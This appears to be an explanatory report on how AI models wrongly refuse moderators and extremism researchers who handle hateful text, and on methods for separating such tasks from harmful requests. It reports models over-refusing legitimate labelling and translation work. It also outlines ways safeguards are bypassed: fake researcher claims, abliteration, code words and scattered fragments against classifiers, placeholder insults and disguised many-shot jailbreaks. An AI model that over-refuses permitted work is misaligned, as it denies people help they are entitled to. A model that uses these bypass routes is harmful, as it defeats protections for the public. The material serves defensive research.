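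The benchmark counts what the model provides, regardless of how the reply begins. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes "hedged compliance", in which a reply opens with a refusal or a warning and then provides everything the user wanted. Campbell and colleagues' phrase search could have counted such a reply as a refusal. This difference in what the two studies counted may explain some of their disagreement.

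A larger version in October used 627 requests and 134 models. Users who said they were terrorists planning an atrocity got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Users who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time, 8.9 times as often. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that the models appeared to respond to the stated purpose instead of the request.

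That slightly overstates the effect, since more than four-fifths of the supposed researchers' requests still produced nothing usable. The ratio of 8.9 also uses an unusual baseline, a confessed terrorist, so it combines the gain from claiming to be a researcher with the loss from confessing to a planned atrocity. The rise from 32% to 42% is a better measure of what the research claim adds.

Both versions asked for help with attacks, so the user wanted the model to write something dangerous, not to label or summarise material it had been given. The results don't measure how often models refuse real researchers, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

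Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the October test, scored 97 out of 100 for safety, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. It is also one of the two models that refused so many of the survivors' interviews. A government or school that chose it for its safety score would have no warning of those refusals.

### Why a claim can help in one case and hurt in another

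The two results are compatible because a claim's value depends on who tends to make it. In the odds form of Bayes' rule:

new odds of an honest user = old odds × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | malicious)

The fraction is the share of honest users who make the claim, divided by the share of malicious users who make it. The claim should make a model more likely to help if the fraction is above 1, and less likely if it is below 1.

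Most students in the competition asked their question without explaining why, as people do when they see nothing wrong with what they're asking. Only about 6% of their prompts contained anything that counted as a claim. If attackers offer a justification more often than that, an unprompted claim of authorisation is slight evidence of bad intent. But a request about explosives looks very suspicious without an explanation, so an honest researcher would be expected to give one.

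The following percentages are invented to show the sizes involved:

| Signal | Honest users who send it | Malicious users who send it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm authorised", in a routine security question | 5% | 10% | Halved |
| "I'm a researcher", in a question about explosives | 60% | 40% | Multiplied by 1.5 |
| The same claim, once attackers know it works | 60% | 60% | No change |
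| A verified employer and identity | 50% | 0.5% | Multiplied by 100 |

The third row shows why a claim that anyone can make is weak evidence. If typing "I'm a researcher" gets better answers, malicious users will type it too, until it no longer distinguishes them from other users. It is then a mistake for a model to keep giving better answers to people who type it, and Tech Against Terrorism's results suggest that many models do.

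Models don't literally make this calculation. Campbell and colleagues suggest their result may arise because a justification signals that a request is sensitive, or because models have learned to associate such phrases with jailbreaks. Training could also have taught the models in Tech Against Terrorism's test to be more forthcoming with researchers. The two studies also used different models. Campbell and colleagues tested three from 2024, and Tech Against Terrorism tested a much wider range two years later. Separating these explanations would require giving the same models both kinds of request, with and without the same claim, and nobody has done that.

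False claims matter far more for the generation prompt, whose output a harasser could use, than for a request for labels.

### Checking who is asking

Verified access replaces a user's stated purpose with something harder to fake. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, announced in February 2026, does this for security work. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of a team. OpenAI then relaxes some safeguards that would otherwise interrupt defensive work, although its usage policies still apply. Students like those in the competition might benefit.

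Other arrangements check different things:

| Arrangement | What the company checks | What the user gets | Use for moderation or extremism research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | A person's identity, or a company's application | Fewer interruptions to security work | None, except where a red-team analyst's work is about cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's image classifier for approved organisations | The organisation | Scores that help trained reviewers decide which pictures to look at first | Some moderation of images, but not of text |
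| Anthropic's operator instructions | The business agrees to Anthropic's policies but describes its own service | Looser or tighter defaults, within limits | Possible for both |
| Anthropic's permission to use Claude Opus 3 | The applicant | An older model | No special treatment of harmful text |

The last row comes from Li and colleagues, who needed Anthropic's permission to include Claude Opus 3 in their comparison. Anthropic's service still blocked three of the 200 harmful requests they sent. Permission to use a model and permission to send it harmful material are evidently separate, and a researcher may need both.

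None of these arrangements lets a verified moderator or extremism researcher submit hateful text and expect fewer refusals. Operator instructions come closest. Operators write these descriptions themselves, but they have an account, pay for the service and can lose access to it, so a false description carries some risk. The description is therefore more informative than a sentence in a chat window, though less informative than a checked identity. It also helps only people who build or buy a product, which excludes a doctoral student using an ordinary chat subscription.

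Published first-hand accounts of language models refusing extremism researchers appear to be scarce, but these researchers have had a similar problem with social media. In 2023, Aaron Zelin, who studies jihadist movements, published a survey of researchers about online platforms taking down their accounts or stored material. Up to 60% of respondents had experienced this. The survey suggests that automated systems have trouble distinguishing people who collect propaganda from people who spread it, but it isn't evidence about language models, and researchers with a complaint may have been more likely to respond.

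Zelin considered an approved list of researchers, a form of verified access. He warned that it could favour established academics over junior ones, people affiliated with an institution over those without one, and researchers in Western countries over those in the global South. The same objections apply to an approved list for language models. Novelists would fare worst, because no employer or professional body can confirm that someone is writing a novel about a kidnapping.

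An approved list can also hurt the people who aren't on it. In the invented figures above, half of honest users and 99.5% of malicious ones are unverified. The odds that an unverified user is honest are therefore roughly half what they were before the list existed, although the user has done nothing differently. If a company lets its models act on that, they may refuse to summarise a pamphlet for the freelance researcher they would previously have helped.

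Extremism researchers may have their own reasons to stay off such a list. If they joined, a company would have a record linking them by name to a large collection of terrorist material, which could be a problem for a researcher who worked under a hostile government or had promised anonymity to a source.

Identity checks also don't help people who run open models on their own computers, as Zhu and colleagues did. They can instead avoid refusals by using "abliterated" versions of open models, which anyone can download. Abliteration finds and cancels the patterns a model uses to recognise harmful requests. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark from 97 to about 3. An abliterated model might well have processed every interview with the survivors, but it would also help someone plan an attack.

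Tech Against Terrorism wants companies that host or sell abliterated models to verify the identity of anyone who downloads a version that fails an independent test. If they did, a university team could probably still get these versions by proving who they were. An independent researcher might not be able to, and someone who had already downloaded a copy could keep using and sharing it.

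## Experiments on telling the task from the text

Anyone can claim a purpose, and the verified-access schemes described above don't cover hateful text. A system therefore has to infer from the conversation whether a user wants harmful text judged or produced. Researchers have tried rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and checking replies instead of requests. Most of their tests used single texts, so applying the results to 200 hateful posts requires some inference.

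### Teaching a model that quoting isn't endorsing

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hatred or falsehood, and it often has to repeat the words it opposes. "Calling refugees 'vermin' is how massacres start" repeats an insult to condemn it, but a careless filter would delete it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often GPT-4 and several older systems made this mistake. The test material paired hateful statements and false claims with replies that countered them.

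GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation when asked whether a text used harmful language or only mentioned it. When asked whether a text was itself hateful or misinformative, it wrongly flagged 9% and 10% of these replies, respectively. The two mistakes tended to occur together. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had mistaken mention for use, but 4.5% of the others. This suggests that one error leads to the other, although some texts may be hard to classify in both respects.

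The team then added to the prompt a definition of use and mention, a statement that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and worked examples. They also told the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the language.

| Prompt for GPT-4 | Replies to hate wrongly flagged | Real hate caught | Replies to misinformation wrongly flagged | Real misinformation caught |
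|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.89% | 80.00% | 10.21% | 91.98% |
| Written distinction only | 5.41% | 79.81% | 7.33% | 89.57% |
| Worked examples only | 5.02% | 79.81% | 5.28% | 86.09% |
| Both, with step-by-step reasoning | 1.55% | 77.61% | 4.18% | 89.57% |

The full prompt removed most of the false alarms about hate and missed only slightly more real hate. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are mainly of historical interest, but the method takes almost no effort to try.

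A moderator's prompt has two layers of quotation, because the moderator quotes every post to the model and some posts quote other people's abuse. Gligorić and colleagues tested the inner layer, where a mistake produces a wrong label. A refusal is more likely to come from a mistake about the outer layer, but they couldn't observe refusals because they limited the model's answer to one of two letters. A moderator could add a sentence telling the model that other people wrote the posts and that it only has to label them. That seems a sensible extension of the study's method, but the results don't show that it prevents refusals.

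Abusers can exploit this approach by pretending to quote others. For example, someone can write "I'm shocked that people say this" above a paragraph of slurs they want others to read. Gligorić and colleagues warn that their fix might let through harmful content in the form of counterspeech.

### Recasting detection as a trial

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, gave nine commercial models 1,178 test posts, each with a picture and text, and asked them to choose one of six labels, such as "racist" or "not hate". With a plain prompt, GPT-5 refused to label 261 posts (22.2%), while none of the other eight models refused more than four.

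The team's alternative, called ARCADE, turns the task into a trial:

1. A "prosecutor" looks for open signs of hate. If it finds any, it makes its case and a "defender" replies once.
2. If it finds none, it searches for hidden hate, such as a stereotype or a metaphor. The system dismisses the case if nothing turns up. Otherwise, the two sides argue for up to three rounds.
3. A "judge" reads the post and the arguments, then chooses the label.

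Another model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, acted as both prosecutor and defender, and GPT-5 acted as judge. GPT-5's refusals fell to 77, or 6.5%. The table groups these refusals by how human and AI labellers labelled the text, the picture, and the two together.

| Text alone | Picture alone | Whole post | Refusals, plain prompt | Refusals, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Hateful | Hateful | 79 | 34 |
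| Hateful | Harmless | Harmless | 46 | 4 |
| Hateful | Hateful | Harmless | 44 | 8 |
| Hateful | Harmless | Hateful | 35 | 3 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Hateful | 34 | 13 |
| Harmless | Hateful | Harmless | 18 | 12 |
| Harmless | Hateful | Hateful | 4 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | 1 | 1 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5 refused roughly 40% of the posts whose text was hateful on its own and 8% of the rest. It refused 90 posts that had hateful text but were harmless as a whole, for example because the picture showed the writer was condemning the words. Its refusals seem to have depended more on the wording than on the meaning of the post or the task.

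The published accuracy figures leave out refused posts, so they understate the improvement in the trial. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 86.9% in the published figures, but from about 63% to 81% if refusals count as errors, which is closer to what a moderator would experience.

Sun and colleagues think the trial works because the model weighs evidence instead of generating hate speech. That is plausible, but GPT-5 also received another model's analysis of each post, including reasons to consider it harmless. The researchers didn't test the courtroom wording by itself, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from describing the task differently.

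Adding a second model also adds a second source of refusals. The trial slightly increased refusals for the other eight models, in most cases from none to six, probably because Qwen's service had rejected six posts at the first step. The method also takes several model calls per post, which is expensive for a busy platform.

An attacker could use the same wording to ask a "judge" which of two poison recipes has the stronger case. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether their method also weakens refusals a model should make.

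### Writing the policy out in full

A moderator who puts more of the policy into words may need fewer harmful demonstrations. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe how they do this at the technology company Cisco. They write a long document, which they call a constitution, for each category of harm. The harassment constitution has more than 300 lines and covers what must be present for the label to apply, how to decide, which cases are exceptions and how the rules work in sample conversations.

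To find gaps in the document, they give it to models from different companies along with the same conversations. When the models disagree, an AI system looks for the passage responsible and drafts a correction, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. The aim is to settle recurring disputes, such as whether criticism of a public figure's work counts as harassment.

Berlin and Swanda tested the result on WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations each model disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about whether the user intended harm. "Short" means a definition of about a paragraph, and "full" means the constitution.

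| Model | Harassment, short | Harassment, full | Hate speech, short | Hate speech, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.4 Mini's disagreements about harassment fell 57-fold, the largest improvement in the study. The models already mostly agreed on hate speech, so there was less room for improvement. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, benefited less. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus about whether a conversation was harmful in any way, Nano had flagged too much, often because it reacted to keywords and ignored the exceptions. A platform that uses a very small model to save money may therefore gain little from a long policy.

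Two models can agree on a reading that the platform would reject, so their agreement doesn't show that the reading is accurate. Berlin and Swanda do report that a series of corrections raised the harassment document's F1 from 0.47 to 0.65, a clear improvement that still leaves many errors.

They never removed the worked examples from their documents, so they didn't test whether a full policy can replace labelled posts. Majumdar and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that a written policy can sometimes be enough. A moderator could reasonably try replacing repetitive demonstrations with rules and keeping a few examples of distinctions that are hard to describe, such as what counts as a veiled threat.

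However, using fewer harmful demonstrations wouldn't make the prompt harmless. Berlin and Swanda kept their constitutions private because the descriptions of harmful behaviour and the sample conversations could be misused. A defence that reacts to harmful text could also react to the policy.

Their way of labelling conversations may be more useful for separating the task from the text. Each conversation gets one label for *intent* (an attempt to cause or obtain harm) and another for *content* (the presence of harmful material). In their example, a user asks a chatbot to summarise a public forum thread that turns out to coordinate abuse against someone. The conversation may contain harmful material, but the user had no harmful intent.

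The labelling prompt belongs in the same group. A company that blocks every conversation with harmful content would block the moderator. Requiring both labels would avoid this if the classifier judges intent correctly, which is the difficult part. In a sample of the remaining disagreements that Berlin and Swanda examined, most cases were ambiguous, and the answer depended on how suspicious the reader was of the user.

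### SafeConstellations: a correction for each task

Other researchers have looked for the task inside the model. A model processes a prompt in a series of stages called layers. Each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers (activations), and changing these numbers changes the model's output.

In *SafeConstellations*, Maskey, Yadav and colleagues (2025) used activations to reduce false refusals. They began with a benchmark of 1,047 prompts, most of which combine a text with one of five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, rephrasing, decoding a cipher and answering questions from a document. Some texts are harmless, some only sound dangerous and others are harmful. A typical prompt is a request to classify the sentiment of a harmful instruction as positive or negative. They count a refusal as false whenever the task is harmless, even if the text is not. They did not count rephrasing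 as a harmless task because people could misuse it.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on three-quarters of the benchmark. For each task, separate the prompts it answered acceptably from those it refused.
2. At each layer, average the activations for each group and subtract the refused average from the answered average. The result is a direction that leads away from refusal for that task.
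3. When a new prompt arrives, compare its activations with the stored averages to identify the task.
4. If the match is strong and the developer has listed the task as harmless, shift the activations in that task's direction, usually at four layers.

In symbols, the direction for task t at a given layer is:

v_t = c_answered − c_refused

The new activations are:

h′ = h + λ · v_t / ‖v_t‖

Each c is a group's average, h is the original activations, λ is the size of the shift and ‖v_t‖ is the length of the direction. For example, suppose the activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for answered translations and (1, 1) for refused ones. The direction would then be (3, 0), so the method would raise the first number and leave the second unchanged.

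On 270 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's false refusals fell from 48 (17.8%) to 13 (4.8%). The rate fell from 46.7% to 8.9% for translation and from 36.4% to 18.2% for sentiment analysis. The model's score on a general knowledge test didn't change. A strong correction that ignored the task reduced false refusals to 7.0%, but it also lowered the knowledge score by about three points and sometimes produced gibberish.

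A moderator who uses a commercial model over the internet can't apply this method, because it needs access to the activations. It also relies on the developer's list of harmless tasks, which applies regardless of how dangerous the text is. If translation is on the list, the system may push the model towards translating a weapon manual as well as an insult. Decoding has a similar problem, since it can make an unreadable recipe readable. The benchmark contains no long runs of demonstrations, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test performance on long prompts.

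### One general correction or one per task?

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, later examined why a correction for each task should work better. They compared false refusals in Llama 3.1 8B with correct refusals of harmful requests. Earlier research had found that one direction in the activations largely controls correct refusals, whatever the request.

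The researchers tried cancelling this general direction to cure false refusals, then tried the SafeConstellations method instead:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | One general correction | One correction per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refusals | 55% | 25% | 0% |
| Correct refusals | 65% | 20% | 30% |

The task-specific method did better on both measures, but it still eliminated more than half of the correct refusals. A company that adopted it because of the 0% figure would get a model much more willing to help with harmful requests. The test was also small, with 48 false refusals and 75 correct ones in the original dataset.

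To see whether the finding applied to other models, the team calculated how well a single direction could summarise the directions for all the tasks. A high figure means one general correction might be enough.

| Model | False refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

For Llama, the results support a separate correction for each task. The case is much weaker for Qwen and Gemma, where a single direction described false refusals nearly as well as correct ones. All three models are small, and the team compared the two corrections only on Llama.

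Llama seems to recognise the task before it refuses. A simple classifier could identify the task from the first layer's activations with 80% accuracy, and from the sixth layer's with 99%. Signs of whether the model would refuse became clear in later layers. The tasks were easy to tell apart because each used much the same wording every time. But the result suggests that a clearer heading won't always help, since a model can identify a request as translation and still refuse because of the text it is asked to translate.

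The researchers also extended the test to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts. They separated tasks that return a bounded answer, such as a list of keywords, from open-ended ones, such as drafting a message. They treated many refusals of open-ended tasks as defensible, because the answer could repeat or extend the harmful material. But bounded answers didn't reliably prevent refusals:

| Task | What the model returns | False refusals |
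|---|---|---|
| Translation | The text in Hindi | 36.7% |
| Sentiment analysis | "Positive", "negative" or "neutral" | 27.7% |
| Finding keywords | A few words from the text | 24.0% |
| Labelling parts of speech | Every word, with its grammatical label | 1.6% |
| Shuffling words | Every word, in random order | 0.5% |

Sentiment analysis is the closest of these tasks to the labelling prompt, and its one-word answers could hardly do harm. Labelling parts of speech repeats the entire text, but Llama almost never refused it, so the amount of harmful text in the answer can't explain these refusals. The comparison is rough because the sentiment figure comes from only 47 prompts and the tasks used different numbers of texts. Evaluators still have reason to test the exact task they need, since a good result on one kind of labelling may not carry over to another.

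### Reading a reply together with its prompt

A separate classifier can check what a model writes, regardless of the model's reasons for refusing or complying. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 worked partly in this way. One classifier checked the prompt, and another checked the reply as the model wrote it, without access to the prompt. Anthropic trained both on synthetic conversations based on a constitution, a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

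*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past this system. In the first, an attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and tells the model to put them together. In the second, the attacker has the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for dangerous chemicals, so a classifier that checks only the reply may classify it as a cooking tip.

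The solution was an exchange classifier, which processes the prompt first and then checks each part of the reply in the context of that prompt. It can detect that "flavouring" stands for a chemical because the prompt sets up the code. Later versions save money by running a cheap check on every exchange and sending only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the protected model's activations.

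| System | What it reads | Production requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | The prompt and the reply separately | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | The reply with its prompt | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | The same, after a cheap first check | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Final version | The same, with a probe as the first check | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

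Reading the two together roughly halved both refusals and the rate of serious weaknesses. The drop in weaknesses is based on small numbers, as testers found 13 in the older design and two in the exchange classifier.

The original 2025 system refused 0.38% of production requests, and the final 2026 version refused 0.05%. Most of that fall must have come from other changes, because the older design in the table refused only 0.073%. These figures aren't strictly false-positive rates, since some of the refused requests may have been attacks.

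The average may also hide differences between professions. When Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Such errors would probably affect chemists and red-team analysts with logs about nerve agents most. A moderator reviewing racist posts should rarely trigger a system designed only to detect weapons content.

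The exchange classifier also assesses the prompt by itself before the reply begins, so it could block the analyst's log full of recipes before the model has written "refused" beside the first one. Waiting for the reply would avoid that, and the classifier could still stop a dangerous answer partway through because it already checks replies as the model writes them. But Cunningham and colleagues didn't test a version that always waits, and removing the early check might make attacks easier.

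### What an output check can do with the three prompts

The same approach could be extended to hate speech, although the experiments above don't cover it. Applied to the three prompts from the first section, it would give these results:

| Prompt | The reply alone | The reply with its prompt | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | "Threat" | A policy label for a quoted post | Allow it |
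| Generation | Twenty hateful posts | Twenty hateful posts that the user asked for | Apply a further test |
| Dialogue | Harmful instructions | A full answer to a harmful question | Block it |

Labelling is the easiest case because software can reject any reply that isn't on a fixed list. With ten possible labels, each one carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Two hundred labels therefore carry at most 664 bits, enough for 83 characters of ordinary text. Even an attacker who made the model use the labels as a secret code would get only about a sentence from each prompt.

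This protection works even if the user lies, because someone who disguises a many-shot jailbreak as a labelling task will receive labels, which are of no use to them. The exceptions are labels that give useful advice, such as verdicts on bomb recipes, and explanations in the model's own words. A platform could check those explanations separately.

The dialogue prompt is also a fairly clear case. An output check doesn't need to count the demonstrations, because a harmful answer is harmful whether the user supplied five or 200. A red-team log with the same exchanges should pass if the reply contains only verdicts.

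The generation prompt remains unresolved, because reading it with the reply can't show whether the user wants to build a classifier or harass people. The further test could consider whether the posts attack a real group, how many the user wants, and whether the company has verified the user's identity. The model can simply refuse requests for weapon instructions, since training a classifier rarely requires a working recipe.

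Sun and colleagues' work shows one way to get around an output check. They had models write hateful captions for their dataset, putting a placeholder where the insult belonged and naming the target group. A program then filled in the insult from a list. This kept the models from refusing, and the purpose was legitimate. But a harasser could do the same, and no classifier inside the conversation would see the finished post.

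### Marking text as quoted

Developers can also mark the 200 posts as data, for example by putting each one in a numbered field and stating that nothing in those fields is an instruction. This tells the model that the posts come from other people, not from its own earlier turns. Quoted text already has no authority to give instructions under OpenAI's published rules. Clear fields could be especially useful for a red-team log, where the model might otherwise mistake old assistant replies for its own.

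Quotation marks may not be enough to prevent false alarms. In Gligorić and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of replies to hate speech that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that didn't. Judging from these percentages, only seven replies had quotation marks, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also expected replies with exact quotations to contain harsher language, which could explain the errors. The result gives no evidence that quotation marks prevent false alarms, though it doesn't show that they cause them.

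A format, like a stated purpose, stops being useful evidence once attackers know about it. If a system relaxed its checks for anything in a field called "posts to label", an attacker would put 200 fake exchanges there and add a harmful question at the end. Anil and colleagues' attack still worked when they changed the speakers' names, and stripping standard role tags doesn't remove tags that an attacker invents.

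The reliability of field markers depends on who controls the format. On a moderation platform, the operator's software can create the fields, insert each post and neutralise any text that imitates the end of a field, so the post's author can't easily get text outside the field. In an ordinary chat window, the user writes the entire prompt and can copy any layout exactly. In both cases, using the markers to help the model understand the task is safer than using them to exempt its reply from checks.

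The table compares the signals a system could use. They are more useful together, because an attacker who fakes the format and the task still has to get a harmful reply past the output check.

| Signal | What it separates | What it can't separate | How easily an attacker can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: harmful text in the prompt | Prompts about harmful subjects from most others | Moderators from attackers | Fairly easily, by using code words or scattering the text |
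| Format: fields, quotation marks and speakers' names | Quoted material from a model's real earlier turns | An honest layout from a copied one | Very easily in a chat window; less easily when an operator's software controls the fields |
| Task: the instruction and the outputs in the demonstrations | Labelling from answering harmful questions | Two people who want the same task for different reasons | Easily, but with little benefit if software restricts the reply to labels |
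| Output: the reply, read with its prompt | Labels and verdicts from harmful instructions | A classifier builder's new hateful posts from a harasser's | Hard with fixed labels; easier in free text, through codes and placeholders |
| Identity: who is asking | Verified users from unverified ones | Verified users who will misuse the reply from those who won't | Very easily if the user only states it; much less easily if a company checks it |
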